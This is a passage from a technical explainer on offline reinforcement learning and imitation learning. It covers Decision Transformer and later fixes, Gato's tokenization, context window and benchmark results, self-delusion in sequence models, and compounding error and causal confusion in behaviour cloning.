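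In both this example and the stitching one, the environment is deterministic, but return conditioning struggles because it learns from whole episodes and the data contain few or no good ones. The same thing happens in AntMaze, a D4RL task in which a simulated four-legged robot has to walk through a maze to a goal, and the recordings contain mostly pieces of the right route. In Brandfonbrener and colleagues' tests, value-based methods beat return conditioning there by a wide margin. But Decision Transformer did best on a task in which a simulated hand manipulates a pen, when the data were only 25 human demonstrations that were good but covered few situations. With 5,000 expert episodes, the value-based methods caught up.

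### Does it take a transformer?

None of this theory depends on the type of network, so it doesn't show how much of Decision Transformer's performance comes from using a transformer. *RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021) replaced the transformer with an ordinary two-layer network that reads only the current state and a target. On twelve D4RL datasets of simulated walking and running, the small network averaged 54.7, Decision Transformer 57.0, and cloning the top 10% of episodes 56.2, while CQL scored highest at 63.0.

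The choice of target mattered more than the choice of network. On AntMaze, the small network averaged 25.6 when given a reward target and 53.5 when given the goal's location. Decision Transformer averaged 19.8 and never scored above 1 on the four larger mazes. Emmons and colleagues speculate that a location helps the network generalise across space. Using a location as the target requires knowing where the goal is, which is more information than a log of rewards provides.

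They also found that the achieved return did not always follow the request. One dataset for the Walker body mixes recordings from a mediocre policy and an expert. Asking for 100 produced about 70, and asking for 110 produced about 105, with no returns in between. The network was in effect selecting one of the two recorded policies. Chen and colleagues had found that achieved returns matched requested returns almost perfectly for Walker, so the match seems to depend on which returns the data contain.

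Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues at Meta AI gave the strongest defence of Decision Transformer in *When Should We Prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2023). They compared it with CQL and with behaviour cloning on all the data, using D4RL and Robomimic, a set of simulated robot arm tasks. The robot arm scores in the table are success rates in percent.

| Data | Decision Transformer | CQL | Cloning all the data |
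|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL, original rewards | 77.5 | 83.6 | 38.7 |
| D4RL, all reward moved to the last step | 76.6 | 40.8 | 38.7 |
| Robot arm, machine-generated recordings, reward only at the end | 88.2 | 30.0 | 57.2 |
| Robot arm, one skilled human | 83.1 | 45.6 | 91.3 |
| Robot arm, humans of mixed skill | 72.2 | 26.5 | 79.6 |

On D4RL, CQL was best when the rewards came at every step, and Decision Transformer was best when they came only at the end. On the machine-generated robot arm recordings, Decision Transformer was best either way, scoring 89.6 against CQL's 35.2 when the rewards came at every step. On human demonstrations, plain behavior cloning beat both. Bhargava and colleagues also found that, given the best episodes first, CQL reached its top score with about 5% of the D4RL data, while Decision Transformer needed about 20%. But adding worse episodes sometimes hurt CQL and never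 hurt Decision Transformer.

The comparison left out filtered cloning, which Omori and colleagues added in July 2025. When all rewards come at the end, the return-to-go stays the same throughout an episode, so it can only show whether the episode was good or bad. Discarding the bad episodes gives a cloning network much the same information. Their small network's narrow win on D4RL supports this argument, but almost nine tenths of its lead comes from one dataset, Hopper's medium-replay, where it scored 93.5 against 71.6. On the robot arm with machine-generated data, cloning the successes reached 89% and Decision Transformer 86%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. These results show that the advantage in the table's second and third rows doesn't require a transformer or a return target, though they don't show that filtered cloning is better.

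Brandfonbrener and colleagues' analysis gives nearly the same guarantees for filtered cloning and return conditioning. Filtered cloning learns from only part of the data. Return conditioning uses all of it, but has to learn how to act for every possible return, which is harder. Return conditioning should therefore do better when bad episodes still contain useful information about how to act, and when there are too few good episodes to learn from alone. This fits Chen and colleagues' results on Atari, where good episodes were scarce.

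These comparisons also leave out tasks where the current observation isn't enough to choose an action, which is where a transformer should help most. Bhargava and colleagues describe their tasks as deterministic and fully observed. In the tests with bodies and arms, the network reads exact measurements such as joint positions, so the current state contains the information it needs. On the robot arm, both teams set Decision Transformer's context to a single step, which left it with no history to attend to. A robot that has only a camera, or that has to remember whether it already picked up a key, may need information from earlier observations. A transformer might be able to use that information, but a small network that reads one observation can't. Omori and colleagues limit their own conclusion to tasks with raw state inputs. Atari does use images, but Chen and colleagues' results there conflict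 with Omi and colleagues'.

The tests also provide little evidence about the effect of luck. Bhargava and colleagues added random noise to the actions only when they ran the trained policies, so the training data contained no lucky successes from that noise. The experiment therefore measured how well the policies handled disturbance. With moderate noise and good data, all three methods lost about the same amount of performance. With stronger noise and poorer data, CQL was the most robust.

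### Asking for an expected return

Paster and colleagues proved that a return-conditioned policy can reliably meet a request exactly when knowing the requested outcome does not help predict how the environment will respond to an action. In the gamble, the achieved return violates this condition, because a return of 1 reveals that the draw was lucky. The average return over all episodes in which the agent gambled satisfies it, because that average is the same whether or not a particular draw was lucky.

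Their method, ESPER, replaces achieved returns with averages of this kind. One network sorts the recorded trajectories into groups, and a second tries to predict the next state from the current state, the action and the group. The first network learns to form groups that help predict the agent's actions but don't help the second network predict the next state. For the gamble, each ideal group would contain all the episodes with the same action. ESPER then labels every trajectory with its group's average return and trains Decision Transformer on these labels as usual. In the example with 18 wins, the labels would be 0.9 and 0.1, and Decision Transformer would choose the good action every time when asked for 0.9.

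On 2048, ESPER won 81% of the time, compared with 57% for Decision Transformer. In Connect Four against an opponent that sometimes neglected a column, it averaged 0.99, where 1 means winning every game, compared with 0.61 for CQL. But ESPER loses much of Decision Transformer's simplicity. It needs a decent model of how the environment behaves, and it trains two networks against each other, which is sensitive to settings. Its results also vary because the same data can be grouped in many ways. ESPER has no specific mechanism for stitching.

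### Asking for the best return seen from each state

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, give up the consistent target instead. A separate network estimates the best return-to-go that any recorded episode earned from the current state, and the policy uses that estimate as its target at every step. In the kitchen, the robot that arrives at the counter from the door now has a target of 1, because the episodes from the window earned 1 from there. A network that reads only the current state will then pick up the cup.

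This solves only part of the problem. At the door, the best recorded return is still 0, so the robot goes to the counter only half the time. Liu and colleagues prove that a version that looks several steps ahead can find the best policy the data support. In theory, their basic version is already at least as good as any policy with a consistent target.

The gains were uneven. Over nine D4RL datasets, the method raised the average score of the small RvS network from 58 to 67 without tuning the target for each task. With a transformer, it raised the average only from 74.7 to 76.5. On the medium-sized AntMaze mazes, where stitching matters most, the method scored no more than 0.5 out of 100.

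Lucky outcomes in the data can also still lead the method to a bad choice. In the choice between a sure 0.9 and a gamble, the best recorded return is 1, so the agent would gamble. Liu and colleagues estimate a high percentile of the returns instead of the maximum, so the agent's choice would depend on the percentile. The 90th percentile of the recorded returns is 0.9, which leads to the sure option, but the 99th, which they used in their main tests, is 1, so the agent would still gamble.

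### Putting values back

The most successful fixes bring back the value functions that Decision Transformer was meant to do without. QT, a method that Liu and colleagues used for comparison, adds a learned value function to the training loss and also uses it to choose which return to request. It averaged 89.8 on the same nine datasets, about 15 points above Decision Transformer. However, QT requires training a value function as well as a transformer, which can be unstable. Some robot models use a related idea, in which the policy is prompted for an action that is better than average.

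*QHyer* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removes the return from the input. It addresses tasks where the agent has to reach a goal and is rewarded only on arrival. A place in a maze that lies on both a successful and a failed route gets a return-to-go of 1 in the successful episode and 0 in the failed one, because the number depends on how the episode ended. QHyer replaces it with an estimate of the probability of reaching the goal after taking a given action in a given state. A network learns this estimate from logged episodes by treating places the agent visited later as if they had been its goals. The policy then conditions on a value near the highest the data support and predicts the action that goes with it.

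Decision Transformer's scores on six AntMaze datasets, each with a maximum of about 100, add up to 126. The best value-based method in the comparison reached 378, and QHyer reached 483. On the two medium-maze datasets, QHyer scored 92 and 94, while Decision Transformer scored less than 1. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the values, because QHyer also changes the architecture, combining attention with Mamba, a design that compresses the past into a running summary. But when Lei and colleagues removed only the values, QHyer performed worse than every version with values.

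QHyer avoids temporal-difference learning by estimating its values from what happened later in the same episode. In the kitchen log, no episode that started at the door ended with the cup delivered, so the estimate would be close to zero unless the network generalised from other starting points. This generalisation is probably easier in a maze, where routes cross in many places and nearby positions look alike. QHyer's guarantees cover only deterministic environments, and its results were weaker on noisy recordings with camera images.

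Other recent work on Decision Transformer does not change how it uses returns to choose actions. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shortens the input much as *Decoupling Return-to-Go* did, but by merging each return into the corresponding state before the transformer reads the sequence. Wang, Liu and colleagues calculate that this cuts the transformer's running time to four ninths of the original. Scores on D4RL also improve, but the policy still imitates whatever actions preceded the requested return in the data, whether or not that return was due to luck.

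## Gato: one network cloned from hundreds of specialist agents

Gato reads recent observations and actions and predicts what a specialist agent would have done next. It uses no requested return or value function. The same weights play Atari games, move simulated bodies, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm, so all of these kinds of data have to fit into one sequence.

### Turning everything into tokens

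Reed and colleagues convert each kind of data by its own rule:

- Text becomes subwords from a vocabulary of 32,000, numbered from 0 to 31,999.
- Images become patches of 16 by 16 pixels, in the order in which one reads a page.
- Discrete values, such as button presses, stay integers between 0 and 1,023.
- Continuous values, such as joint angles and arm velocities, go into 1,024 equal bins between −1 and 1. The bins take the numbers from 32,000 to 33,023, just above those for text.

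The actions already lie between −1 and 1, but sensor readings can be much larger. Gato therefore first puts the readings through mu-law encoding, a logarithmic scale:

F(x) = sgn(x) × log(100|x| + 1) / log(100 × 256 + 1)

Here sgn(x) is the sign of x. A reading of 256 becomes 1. A reading of 0.1 becomes 0.24 and a reading of 1 becomes 0.45, so they are 112 bins apart. If Gato divided every reading by 256 instead, they would be two bins apart, and the network could hardly distinguish a slow movement from one ten times as fast.

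Gato looks up a learned vector for each numbered token. Image patches have no number, so a small convolutional network turns each one into a vector. Gato also adds learned vectors that mark a patch's place in its image and a token's place in its time step.

These rules are general, but someone still has to apply them to each new body or game. *Game-TARS* (2025), a paper on game-playing agents, argued that Gato's mixture of action formats therefore fell short of a universal interface. It favours giving the agent only the screen and letting it use a keyboard and mouse, as a person would. Google DeepMind's SIMA project took this approach, and *SIMA 2* (2025) reports that its agent could carry out non-trivial tasks in two games absent from its training.

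### Training and acting

Within each time step, the observation tokens come first, then a separator, then the action tokens. The steps follow one another in time. Gato learns by predicting each token from the ones before it, with the loss

L = − Σ m(l) log p(s_l | s_1, …, s_{l−1})

where s_l is the token at position l. The mask m(l) is 1 if that token is text or part of an action, and 0 otherwise. The network therefore reads camera images and joint angles but gets no credit for predicting them. This saves it from learning to draw, although a successor later found some use in that skill. Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues (2023), in *RoboCat*, built a robot agent on Gato's architecture and stored its images as tokens from a fixed codebook, which a transformer can predict like words. Training it to predict the image five steps ahead as well as the action improved its performance.

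The network also needs input that identifies its task, since two tasks can involve the same arm and cameras. Reed and colleagues began 25% of the training sequences with a prompt, a piece of another episode by the same specialist on the same task. Half of these prompts come from the end of the episode, to show the goal, and half from a random point.

To use Gato on a task:

1. The user supplies a successful demonstration, and the program puts its first 1,024 tokens into the sequence.
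2. The environment sends an observation, which the program converts into tokens and appends.
3. Gato samples the action one token at a time, and each sampled token becomes part of the input for the next.
4. The program converts the tokens back into button presses or arm velocities and sends them to the environment. The loop then repeats from step 2.

A Decision Transformer user specifies the return the network should aim for. The return doesn't identify the task, but it doesn't need to when each game has its own network. A Gato user instead shows the network the task, and cannot request better performance than usual. Reed and colleagues used rewards only to select episodes before training, so Gato never receives them as input.

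RoboCat replaced the demonstration with a goal image, a picture of the finished task. Every episode is a successful example of reaching its own last image, so Bousmalis and colleagues could also train on failed episodes. A robot that was supposed to put an apple in a bowl but put it on the table instead has still shown how to put an apple on a table.

### A third of a second of memory

Gato's context window holds 1,024 tokens, which is very little for a robot. The block-stacking arm receives 20 commands a second. Each step includes two camera images of 128 by 128 pixels, and each image is divided into 64 patches (8 × 8), so the images alone take 128 tokens. The action takes five more, for the gripper's velocity in three directions, the wrist's rotation, and the opening or closing of the fingers. Each step also includes readings of the arm's position and a separator.

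The real-robot dataset has about 980 million tokens in 15,700 episodes of 400 steps each, or about 156 tokens per step. Gato's context window therefore holds about 6.6 steps, which is a third of a second. A full stacking attempt lasts 20 seconds and takes about 62,000 tokens, roughly 60 times what the window holds.

Decision Transformer uses far fewer tokens per step than Gato because it turns a whole image into one token. Even in Pong, where Chen and colleagues gave it a longer context of 50 steps, its input is only 150 tokens, fewer than Gato uses for one step of the robot arm. Gato's extra tokens let its attention layers attend to separate parts of an image.

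A real arm keeps moving while Gato computes, and at 20 commands a second, Gato has 0.05 seconds for each. Reed and colleagues had to cut the context to a single step. They also blanked out the robot's action tokens in the network's input during training, so that it could produce all five at once, each without seeing the other four. Even with both changes, it took about 0.01 seconds too long. A one-step context seems to leave no room for a demonstration as a prompt, but the network may not have needed one, since the arm's only task was to put the red block on the blue one.

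The same time limit explains Gato's size. At 1.2 billion parameters, it was about as large as a model could be and still control the arm in real time on the attached graphics card. Reed and colleagues expected better hardware to raise that limit. PaLM, the language model in SayCan, is 450 times as large, but it only has to pick the next skill every few seconds.

### The recordings

Gato's control data cover 596 tasks and about 63 million episodes. They include Atari and other video games, simulated walking bodies, simulated and real robot arms, and DeepMind Lab, a collection of first-person 3D levels. Reed and colleagues recorded most of the episodes from reinforcement learning agents while each agent trained on a single task.

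Control data makes up about 85% of the training mix by sampling weight, not by raw size. Each batch draws roughly equally from the domains, with extra weight for larger and better datasets. Otherwise, the hundreds of billions of tokens from simulated walking bodies would have left little room in each batch for the 980 million from the real robot arm.

Agents often play badly while they are still learning, so Reed and colleagues dropped every episode that earned less than 80% of the expert return. They define the expert return as the highest average return over any run of consecutive episodes, where a run is 1,000 episodes or a tenth of the total, whichever is smaller. If an agent records 20,000 episodes of a game and its best run of 1,000 averages 500 points, Gato trains only on the episodes with at least 400 points. This removes the agent's early episodes, except any that scored that high.

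### Scores on the tasks it trained on

Reed and colleagues ran Gato 50 times on each simulated control task and scored it on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is the performance of the specialist whose behaviour it copied. Gato scored above 50 on more than 450 of 604 tasks.

The count is a weaker measure of breadth than it appears. DeepMind Lab contributes 254 of the tasks, and Gato averaged 91.4 there, compared with 30.9 on Atari. Most DeepMind Lab levels keep almost the same map from one episode to the next, which probably makes them easier to imitate. If Gato passed the mark on almost all of those levels, it did so on only about 200 of the other 350 tasks.

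Atari specialists often play far better than people, so a fraction of a specialist's score can still beat a human. Gato matched or beat the average human on 23 of 51 games. Reed and colleagues trained a network of the same design and size on Atari alone, and it beat the average human on 44. Sharing a network with hundreds of other tasks therefore made Gato much worse at Atari. Reed and colleagues take the gap as a sign that a larger Gato would do better, which is plausible, but only about a fifth of Gato's training was on Atari. The comparison can't show how much of the gap came from having too few parameters and how much from having less Atari training.

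*A Generalist Agent* tested the effect of size more directly with networks of 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters. After training on the same amount of data, each larger network had a clearly higher average score across all the control domains. Three sizes are too few to predict how far this trend would continue, and all three networks were small enough to run in real time or close to it.

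*Beyond Pick-and-Place* (Lee, Devin and colleagues, 2021) introduced the stacking benchmark used for the real arm, and its results can be compared with Gato's. The blocks have slanted sides, narrow tops or many faces, and the robot is tested on five sets of three. Some sets need more than picking up and putting down. In one, the robot may have to use the red block to tip the blue one onto a flat side. Each attempt is limited to 20 seconds, and a stack counts only if it is standing at the end. In the harder version of the benchmark, the robot never trains on the test shapes. Gato succeeded 50.2% of the time there, and a network that Lee and colleagues had trained only for stacking, by cloning successful attempts, succeeded 49.0% of the time. In the version where the robot may practise on the test shapes, an earlier Gato scored 75.6% and the cloning network 74.6%. Gato therefore matched a specialist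 that was also trained by cloning.

### What cloning experts can and cannot exceed

The stacking benchmark also shows how good that kind of specialist is, because Lee and colleagues trained two networks on recordings of each robot policy. One cloned only the successful attempts. The other used offline reinforcement learning on all attempts, weighting each recorded action by how much better a learned value function rated it than the policy's usual choice.

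| Success on the real arm | Policy that made the recordings | Cloning its successes | Offline reinforcement learning on all its attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test shapes never seen in training | 32.6% | 49.0% | 55.6% |
| Test shapes seen in training | 69.6% | 74.6% | 81.6% |

Cloning can clearly beat the average of the policy it copies. If a robot sometimes grasps a block well and sometimes badly, its successful attempts contain a higher proportion of good grasps than the rest, so a network trained on them grasps well more often. Gato's 80% filter works the same way. But the filter keeps or discards whole episodes, so it discards a perfect grasp if the robot later knocked the tower over and keeps a clumsy one if the stack happened to stand. The value function can score the grasp itself, which probably explains much of the last column's lead.

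Cloning also depends on the best performance of the policy that generated the data. The Atari-only network scored below the average human on seven games, and the specialists that supplied its data were below the average human on those games too. Gato's training also doesn't reward stitching, which means combining good parts of different episodes into a better one.

Later work on the same arm achieved higher success rates with reinforcement learning. In *Mastering Stacking of Diverse Shapes with Large-Scale Iterative Reinforcement Learning*, Lampe, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2023) had robots learn from scratch over about 330,000 attempts, but the resulting policies succeeded only 26% of the time. Offline reinforcement learning on those recordings produced a policy that succeeded 92% of the time, and a second round of training after another 70,000 attempts raised this to 96%. That was on the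 version of the task that allows practice on the test shapes, where cloning had reached about 75%. The comparison isn't clean, because Lampe and colleagues had several times as much real data and their robot could also sense forces at its wrist and joints. In an earlier test, force sensing had raised success on the hardest set from 43% to 78%.

A cloned network can also perform much worse than its teacher. In simulation, Lee and colleagues trained a camera-based network to copy a teacher that knew the exact position of every block and succeeded 79.3% of the time. Plain cloning reached only 52.4%, although the teacher produced fresh examples throughout training. The student reached 74.2% when it controlled the simulated arm during training and the teacher supplied the right action at each point. Plain cloning did worse because it gave the student no examples of the situations its own errors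 led to.

Gato's filter probably makes it harder to learn to recover from mistakes, since it is most likely to remove episodes with bad mistakes. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) describes a later agent with the same trouble. Its training began with a supervised stage across robot arms, games and software. This stage produced a capable agent that rarely recovered from its mistakes, which its developers blamed on a lack of variety in the data.

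Lee and colleagues, however, found that a student can outperform its teacher when it has better information. In simulation, on shapes absent from training, a student trained by supervised imitation succeeded 56.0% of the time, compared with 47.8% for its teacher. The teacher relied on a numerical description of each block, and the descriptions of the test shapes were unlike any it had seen in training, while the student could judge the shapes from its cameras.

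Another way to use imperfect play is to keep the rewards in the sequence. *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (Lee, Nachum and colleagues, 2022), published in the same month as Gato, trained a single return-conditioned transformer on up to 46 Atari games. The model played at close to human level and did better than behaviour cloning. The evidence is mixed, though, because a later tuning study by Omi and colleagues found that cloning did better.

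### Why a demonstration of a new environment did not help

A demonstration in the prompt shows Gato which task to do. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, can do some new tasks after seeing a few worked examples in its prompt. In early experiments, Reed and colleagues prompted Gato with demonstrations from new environments and found no significant improvement over giving it no prompt. For tasks held out of training, they fine-tuned the network instead.

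"A Generalist Agent" attributes this to the context window, and the arithmetic supports that explanation. The default prompt is the first 1,024 tokens of a demonstration, which on the stacking arm covers only the first third of a second. By then the gripper has barely started to move, so the prompt doesn't show which block it will pick up or where it will put it. Changing the structure of the prompts made little difference either, as one would expect if every version was too short to be informative. RoboCat had a worse version of the same problem, because its goal image took up space at every step and its 1,024 tokens held only about three steps.

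A longer window might not have been enough. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in their survey, *In-Context Learning for Robots*, that a policy uses its context only in ways it learned in training. Three quarters of Gato's training sequences had no prompt. The rest had a prompt from the same task, but the network could often have recognised the task from the current images alone. Gato could therefore reach a low loss while mostly ignoring the demonstration, except to tell similar tasks apart. Reed and colleagues' experiments don't show how much of the failure was due to this training and how much to the short window.

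Later systems were trained specifically to imitate demonstrations given in a prompt. *In-Context Imitation Learning via Next-Token Prediction* (2024) describes a robot policy trained to continue a sequence of several demonstrations. It was tested on tasks absent from its training, with the objects arranged differently from the demonstration so that copying the recorded movements would fail. *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (2026) lists it among the systems that succeed at this kind of imitation. Another approach works within a small context window and selects its contents more carefully. *Similar Is Not Useful* (2026) describes two such systems, REGENT and RICL, which search a store of demonstrations for the moments most like the present one and give the policy only those. This lets REGENT adapt to unseen environments without any change to its weights.

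Gato's short context window was the main explanation for its failure to learn from demonstrations in its prompt. Large language models have windows long enough to hold whole demonstrations, so they can be tested without that limit. *LMAct*, a benchmark from December 2024, showed models a recorded episode and then tested them on exactly the same episode. The models could mostly reproduce the recorded actions, with slightly more errors towards the end, but this only requires finding the right place in the recording and copying from it. Using a demonstration in a new situation is harder. *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* cites a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues in which a single demonstration gave no overall gain when a language model chose the actions directly.

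## When a model mistakes its own actions for evidence

Every action that Gato samples goes into its context, where it looks exactly like an action from a recording. Each recording came from a specialist trained on the task at hand, so the recorded actions contain information about that task. Gato's own actions add none, because Gato chose them using only what was already in its context. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) showed that a sequence model that ignores this difference draws false conclusions about its task, an error they call self-delusion. Several of them, including Reed, later worked on Gato.

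### Two levers

Suppose a robot faces two levers. The left one is correct in half of all episodes and the right one in the other half, and the robot's observations don't show which. The demonstrator knows, and pulls the correct lever 90% of the time. We train a sequence model on an unlimited log of these demonstrations.

When the model reads a recording that begins with a left pull, the probability that left is correct is

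0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

This is the right conclusion, because the demonstrator knew the answer. When the model acts with nothing in its context, it gives each lever a probability of 0.5. Suppose it samples left. This choice was random, so the probability that left is correct is still 0.5. But the context now begins with a left pull, and in the log, nine out of ten sequences that begin this way came from episodes in which left was correct. The model therefore pulls left again with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

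Feedback may not correct the error. Suppose the correct lever pays out three times in four and the wrong one once in four. The model pulls left and gets nothing. The missing payment is evidence of 3 to 1 against left, so the probability that left is correct should fall from 0.5 to 0.25. But the model also counts its own pull as evidence of 9 to 1 in favour of left, so its estimate rises to 0.75. After a second unpaid pull its estimate is 0.9, when the correct figure is 0.1. The model therefore becomes more confident in left each time it pulls left and gets nothing. This inference was sound in the log, because a demonstrator who keeps pulling a lever that doesn't pay presumably has other evidence that it is the correct one.

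Ortega and colleagues simulated a version with five levers, the same payment rates, and a demonstrator who picked the best lever 60% of the time. When the model treated its own pulls as evidence, it settled on a wrong lever in two of three runs. In one of those runs, it pulled the third lever 19 times out of 20, although that lever paid only five times.

### Treating an action as an intervention

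The remedy comes from causal inference, where do(a) means that something outside the modelled process set the action to a. Write θ for the hidden task and o for the result of the action. The two ways of updating are

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The second line leaves out P(a | θ), the chance that a demonstrator who knew the task would have taken this action. In the lever example, it is 0.9 for one task and 0.1 for the other. Without it, the probability that left is correct stays at 0.5 after the model first pulls left, then falls to 0.25 if the pull gives no reward. The model then pulls left again only 30% of the time.

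Acting on these probabilities amounts to picking a task at random, with each task's chance equal to its current probability, and doing what the demonstrator would do in it. This is Thompson sampling, an old method for deciding how much to explore. In the simulation with five levers, all three runs that used it tried several levers and then mostly pulled the best one.

A trained transformer can't simply apply the second formula, because it outputs the probability of the next token and has no separate P(a | θ) to remove. Ortega and colleagues therefore change the training. For observations, the model predicts the next one and the loss compares the prediction with what happened, as usual. They call this a factual teaching signal. For actions they use a counterfactual one:

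1. The model predicts the demonstrator's action, then samples its own action from that prediction.
2. The demonstrator, who knows the task, reveals what it would have done. The loss depends on the probability the model gave to that action.
3. The training procedure discards the demonstrator's action. The model's own action goes into the sequence, and the environment responds to it.

With this training, half of the sequences that begin with a left pull come from episodes in which the right lever is correct. Across these sequences, the demonstrator's next choice is left half the time, so the network learns 0.5 instead of 0.82.

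This requires a demonstrator who can respond during training, and Gato had only recordings. Ortega and colleagues leave learning from recordings alone as an open problem, and more data doesn't solve it. If the model samples a left pull where the recorded demonstrator pulled right, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Another recording that begins with a left pull can't fill the gap, because it probably comes from an episode with a different correct lever. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) describes a compromise in which the model learns the structure of the task from recordings, which takes most of the data, and then a little fine-tuning in live interaction removes the delusion.

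### What Gato's prompt does, and when the problem disappears

The demonstration in Gato's prompt comes from an agent that had learned the task, so its actions are real evidence. If the prompt shows three left pulls, the odds for left are 729 to 1. If the model then pulls right by chance, it wrongly treats this as evidence and cuts the odds to 81 to 1, but left still has a probability of almost 0.99. Without the prompt, the same pull would have lowered the probability of left from 0.5 to 0.1.

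The prompt can outweigh the error but doesn't remove it. The network still treats each of its own actions as evidence, and enough of them can outweigh the prompt. The prompt also drops out of the context window as new steps arrive. Reed and colleagues gave Gato an extra memory of earlier tokens when they ran it, which delays the loss but doesn't prevent it. The problem hardly arose on the real robot arm, where Gato received only the current step.

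Ortega and colleagues give one general exception. Conditioning on an action is equivalent to intervening on it if no unseen factor (a hidden confounder) influenced both the demonstrator's actions and the results. A sign above the correct lever would be enough to meet this condition. Many of Gato's tasks come close, since an Atari screen shows which game is running. The risk is greater when several tasks use the same arm and blocks.

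The hidden factor can also be the skill of the recorded player. Chen and colleagues suggested that a longer context helps Decision Transformer on Atari by letting it identify which recorded policy it is continuing. If so, a few clumsy moves of its own could make the network continue as a clumsy player would, although the requested return pushes it toward better play. Ortega and colleagues point out that the user chooses this return, so it is not evidence about the hidden state of the world, but the network treats it as evidence. Decision Transformer's gamble when asked for a return of 1 is an example.

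### Small errors that compound

Self-delusion affects even a model that predicts the log perfectly, whereas compounding error begins with an imperfect prediction, as when the robot stops short of the counter.

The classic analysis is in Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Let an episode have T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the chance that the clone departs from the expert's action in a state the expert visits. Then

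clone's cost − expert's cost ≤ T²ε

The bound grows with the square of T because a mistake can happen at any of T steps and spoil all the steps after it. For a block-stacking attempt of 400 steps with ε at 0.001, the bound on the expected number of spoiled steps is 160. If each mistake affected only its own step, the expected number would be 0.4. Some problems do show this quadratic growth, so nobody can improve the bound without further assumptions.

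The correction method that Ross and colleagues proposed is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run that policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the data, train a new policy on everything, and repeat.

The extra cost is then roughly uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over right after it, and ε is now the error in states the policy itself reaches. If the expert can always recover at a cost of 5, the limit in the stacking example falls from 160 to about 2. If a mistake is irreversible, like a broken cup, u can be as large as T, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than cloning's. Lee and colleagues' simulated block-stacking student learned in much this way, and it beat plain cloning once it controlled the arm itself.

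DAgger closely resembles counterfactual teaching, because in both the model acts and an expert says what they would have done. But DAgger helps less as the model gets better at predicting the expert, because a model that makes few errors seldom reaches unfamiliar states. In the lever example, the model goes wrong even though the log already contains every possible sequence of pulls many times over.

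### Does cloning really get worse with longer episodes?

The quadratic penalty turns out to depend on how one trains the clone. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss, the loss that Gato and ordinary language models use. For an expert that always takes the same action in the same state, they proved that

expert's return − clone's return ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n

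Here R is the largest possible total reward, n is the number of recorded episodes, |Π| is the number of policies that training can choose from, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Episode length doesn't appear in the formula. If a success earns a reward of 1 and there are a million candidate policies, about 1,400 episodes of any length bring the clone within 0.1 of the expert with 95% confidence.

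The logarithmic loss is summed over a whole episode, so a low loss means the clone is unlikely to depart from the expert at any point. A departure reduces the total reward by at most R, the maximum for an episode, however early it happens. If the agent can earn a reward on every step, R grows with the length of the episode, so the possible reduction does too, but only linearly.

The theorem assumes that one of the candidate policies matches the expert exactly, which fails when the expert knows something the model can't see. For example, no policy that reads only the history of pulls can imitate a demonstrator who knows the correct lever. The result without a horizon penalty also requires using the same network at every step. If each step has its own policy, the quadratic growth can return and DAgger can regain its advantage. In experiments on a simulated walking body and the Atari game BeamRider,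 Foster and colleagues found that longer episodes did not make the clones worse relative to the expert.

Foster and colleagues' argument relies on the clone matching the expert's action exactly. That is possible when the action is a button press, but not when it is a robot command such as a velocity, which the clone can only approximate. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the clone's error can then grow exponentially with the length of the episode, even if the expert is smooth and predictable and the physical system damps out disturbances by itself.

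The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert. Each expert's actions would destabilise the other system, and the recordings don't show which system the imitating model is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it wouldn't imitate the expert. In a simulation of such a system, a network trained with squared error drifted badly, and over a long run sending no commands beat every learned policy.

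The theorem covers policies that respond smoothly to the current state, with at most some fixed random noise. Simchowitz and colleagues see this as a reason to use two techniques that are now common in robotics. Diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from a random one, did better in their simulation. Action chunking, in which the robot carries out several predicted actions before looking again, improved the results further. Plain cloning also works if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of states. But if disturbances grow on their own, no method that learns only from the expert's recordings avoids the exponential error in the worst case.

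These are worst cases, and Foster and colleagues' walking body also had continuous actions. Chunking does matter in practice. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) trained policies on unlimited simulated demonstrations designed to resemble human ones. On two tasks, policies that chose one action at a time failed almost completely, while policies that committed to 25 actions worked. Compounding error may explain only part of this difference. A policy that chose every action separately, but from an observation randomly delayed by up to nine steps, also did well, even though it sampled as often as the policies that failed and its errors had as many chances to accumulate.

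### Copying the previous action

A cloned policy can also fail by relying on the wrong input. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of a network that learns to drive from camera images that include the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. When the network drives, the light stays off until the network brakes, so the network never starts braking.

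*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* calls this mistake causal confusion, and tested for it by printing the player's previous action as a small number in the corner of the Pong screen. A network trained with the number predicted the expert's actions better than one trained without it, but played worse. The paper also cites earlier results on a simulated car. A network that could see the car's past path predicted held-out driving better than one that couldn't, but it covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions.

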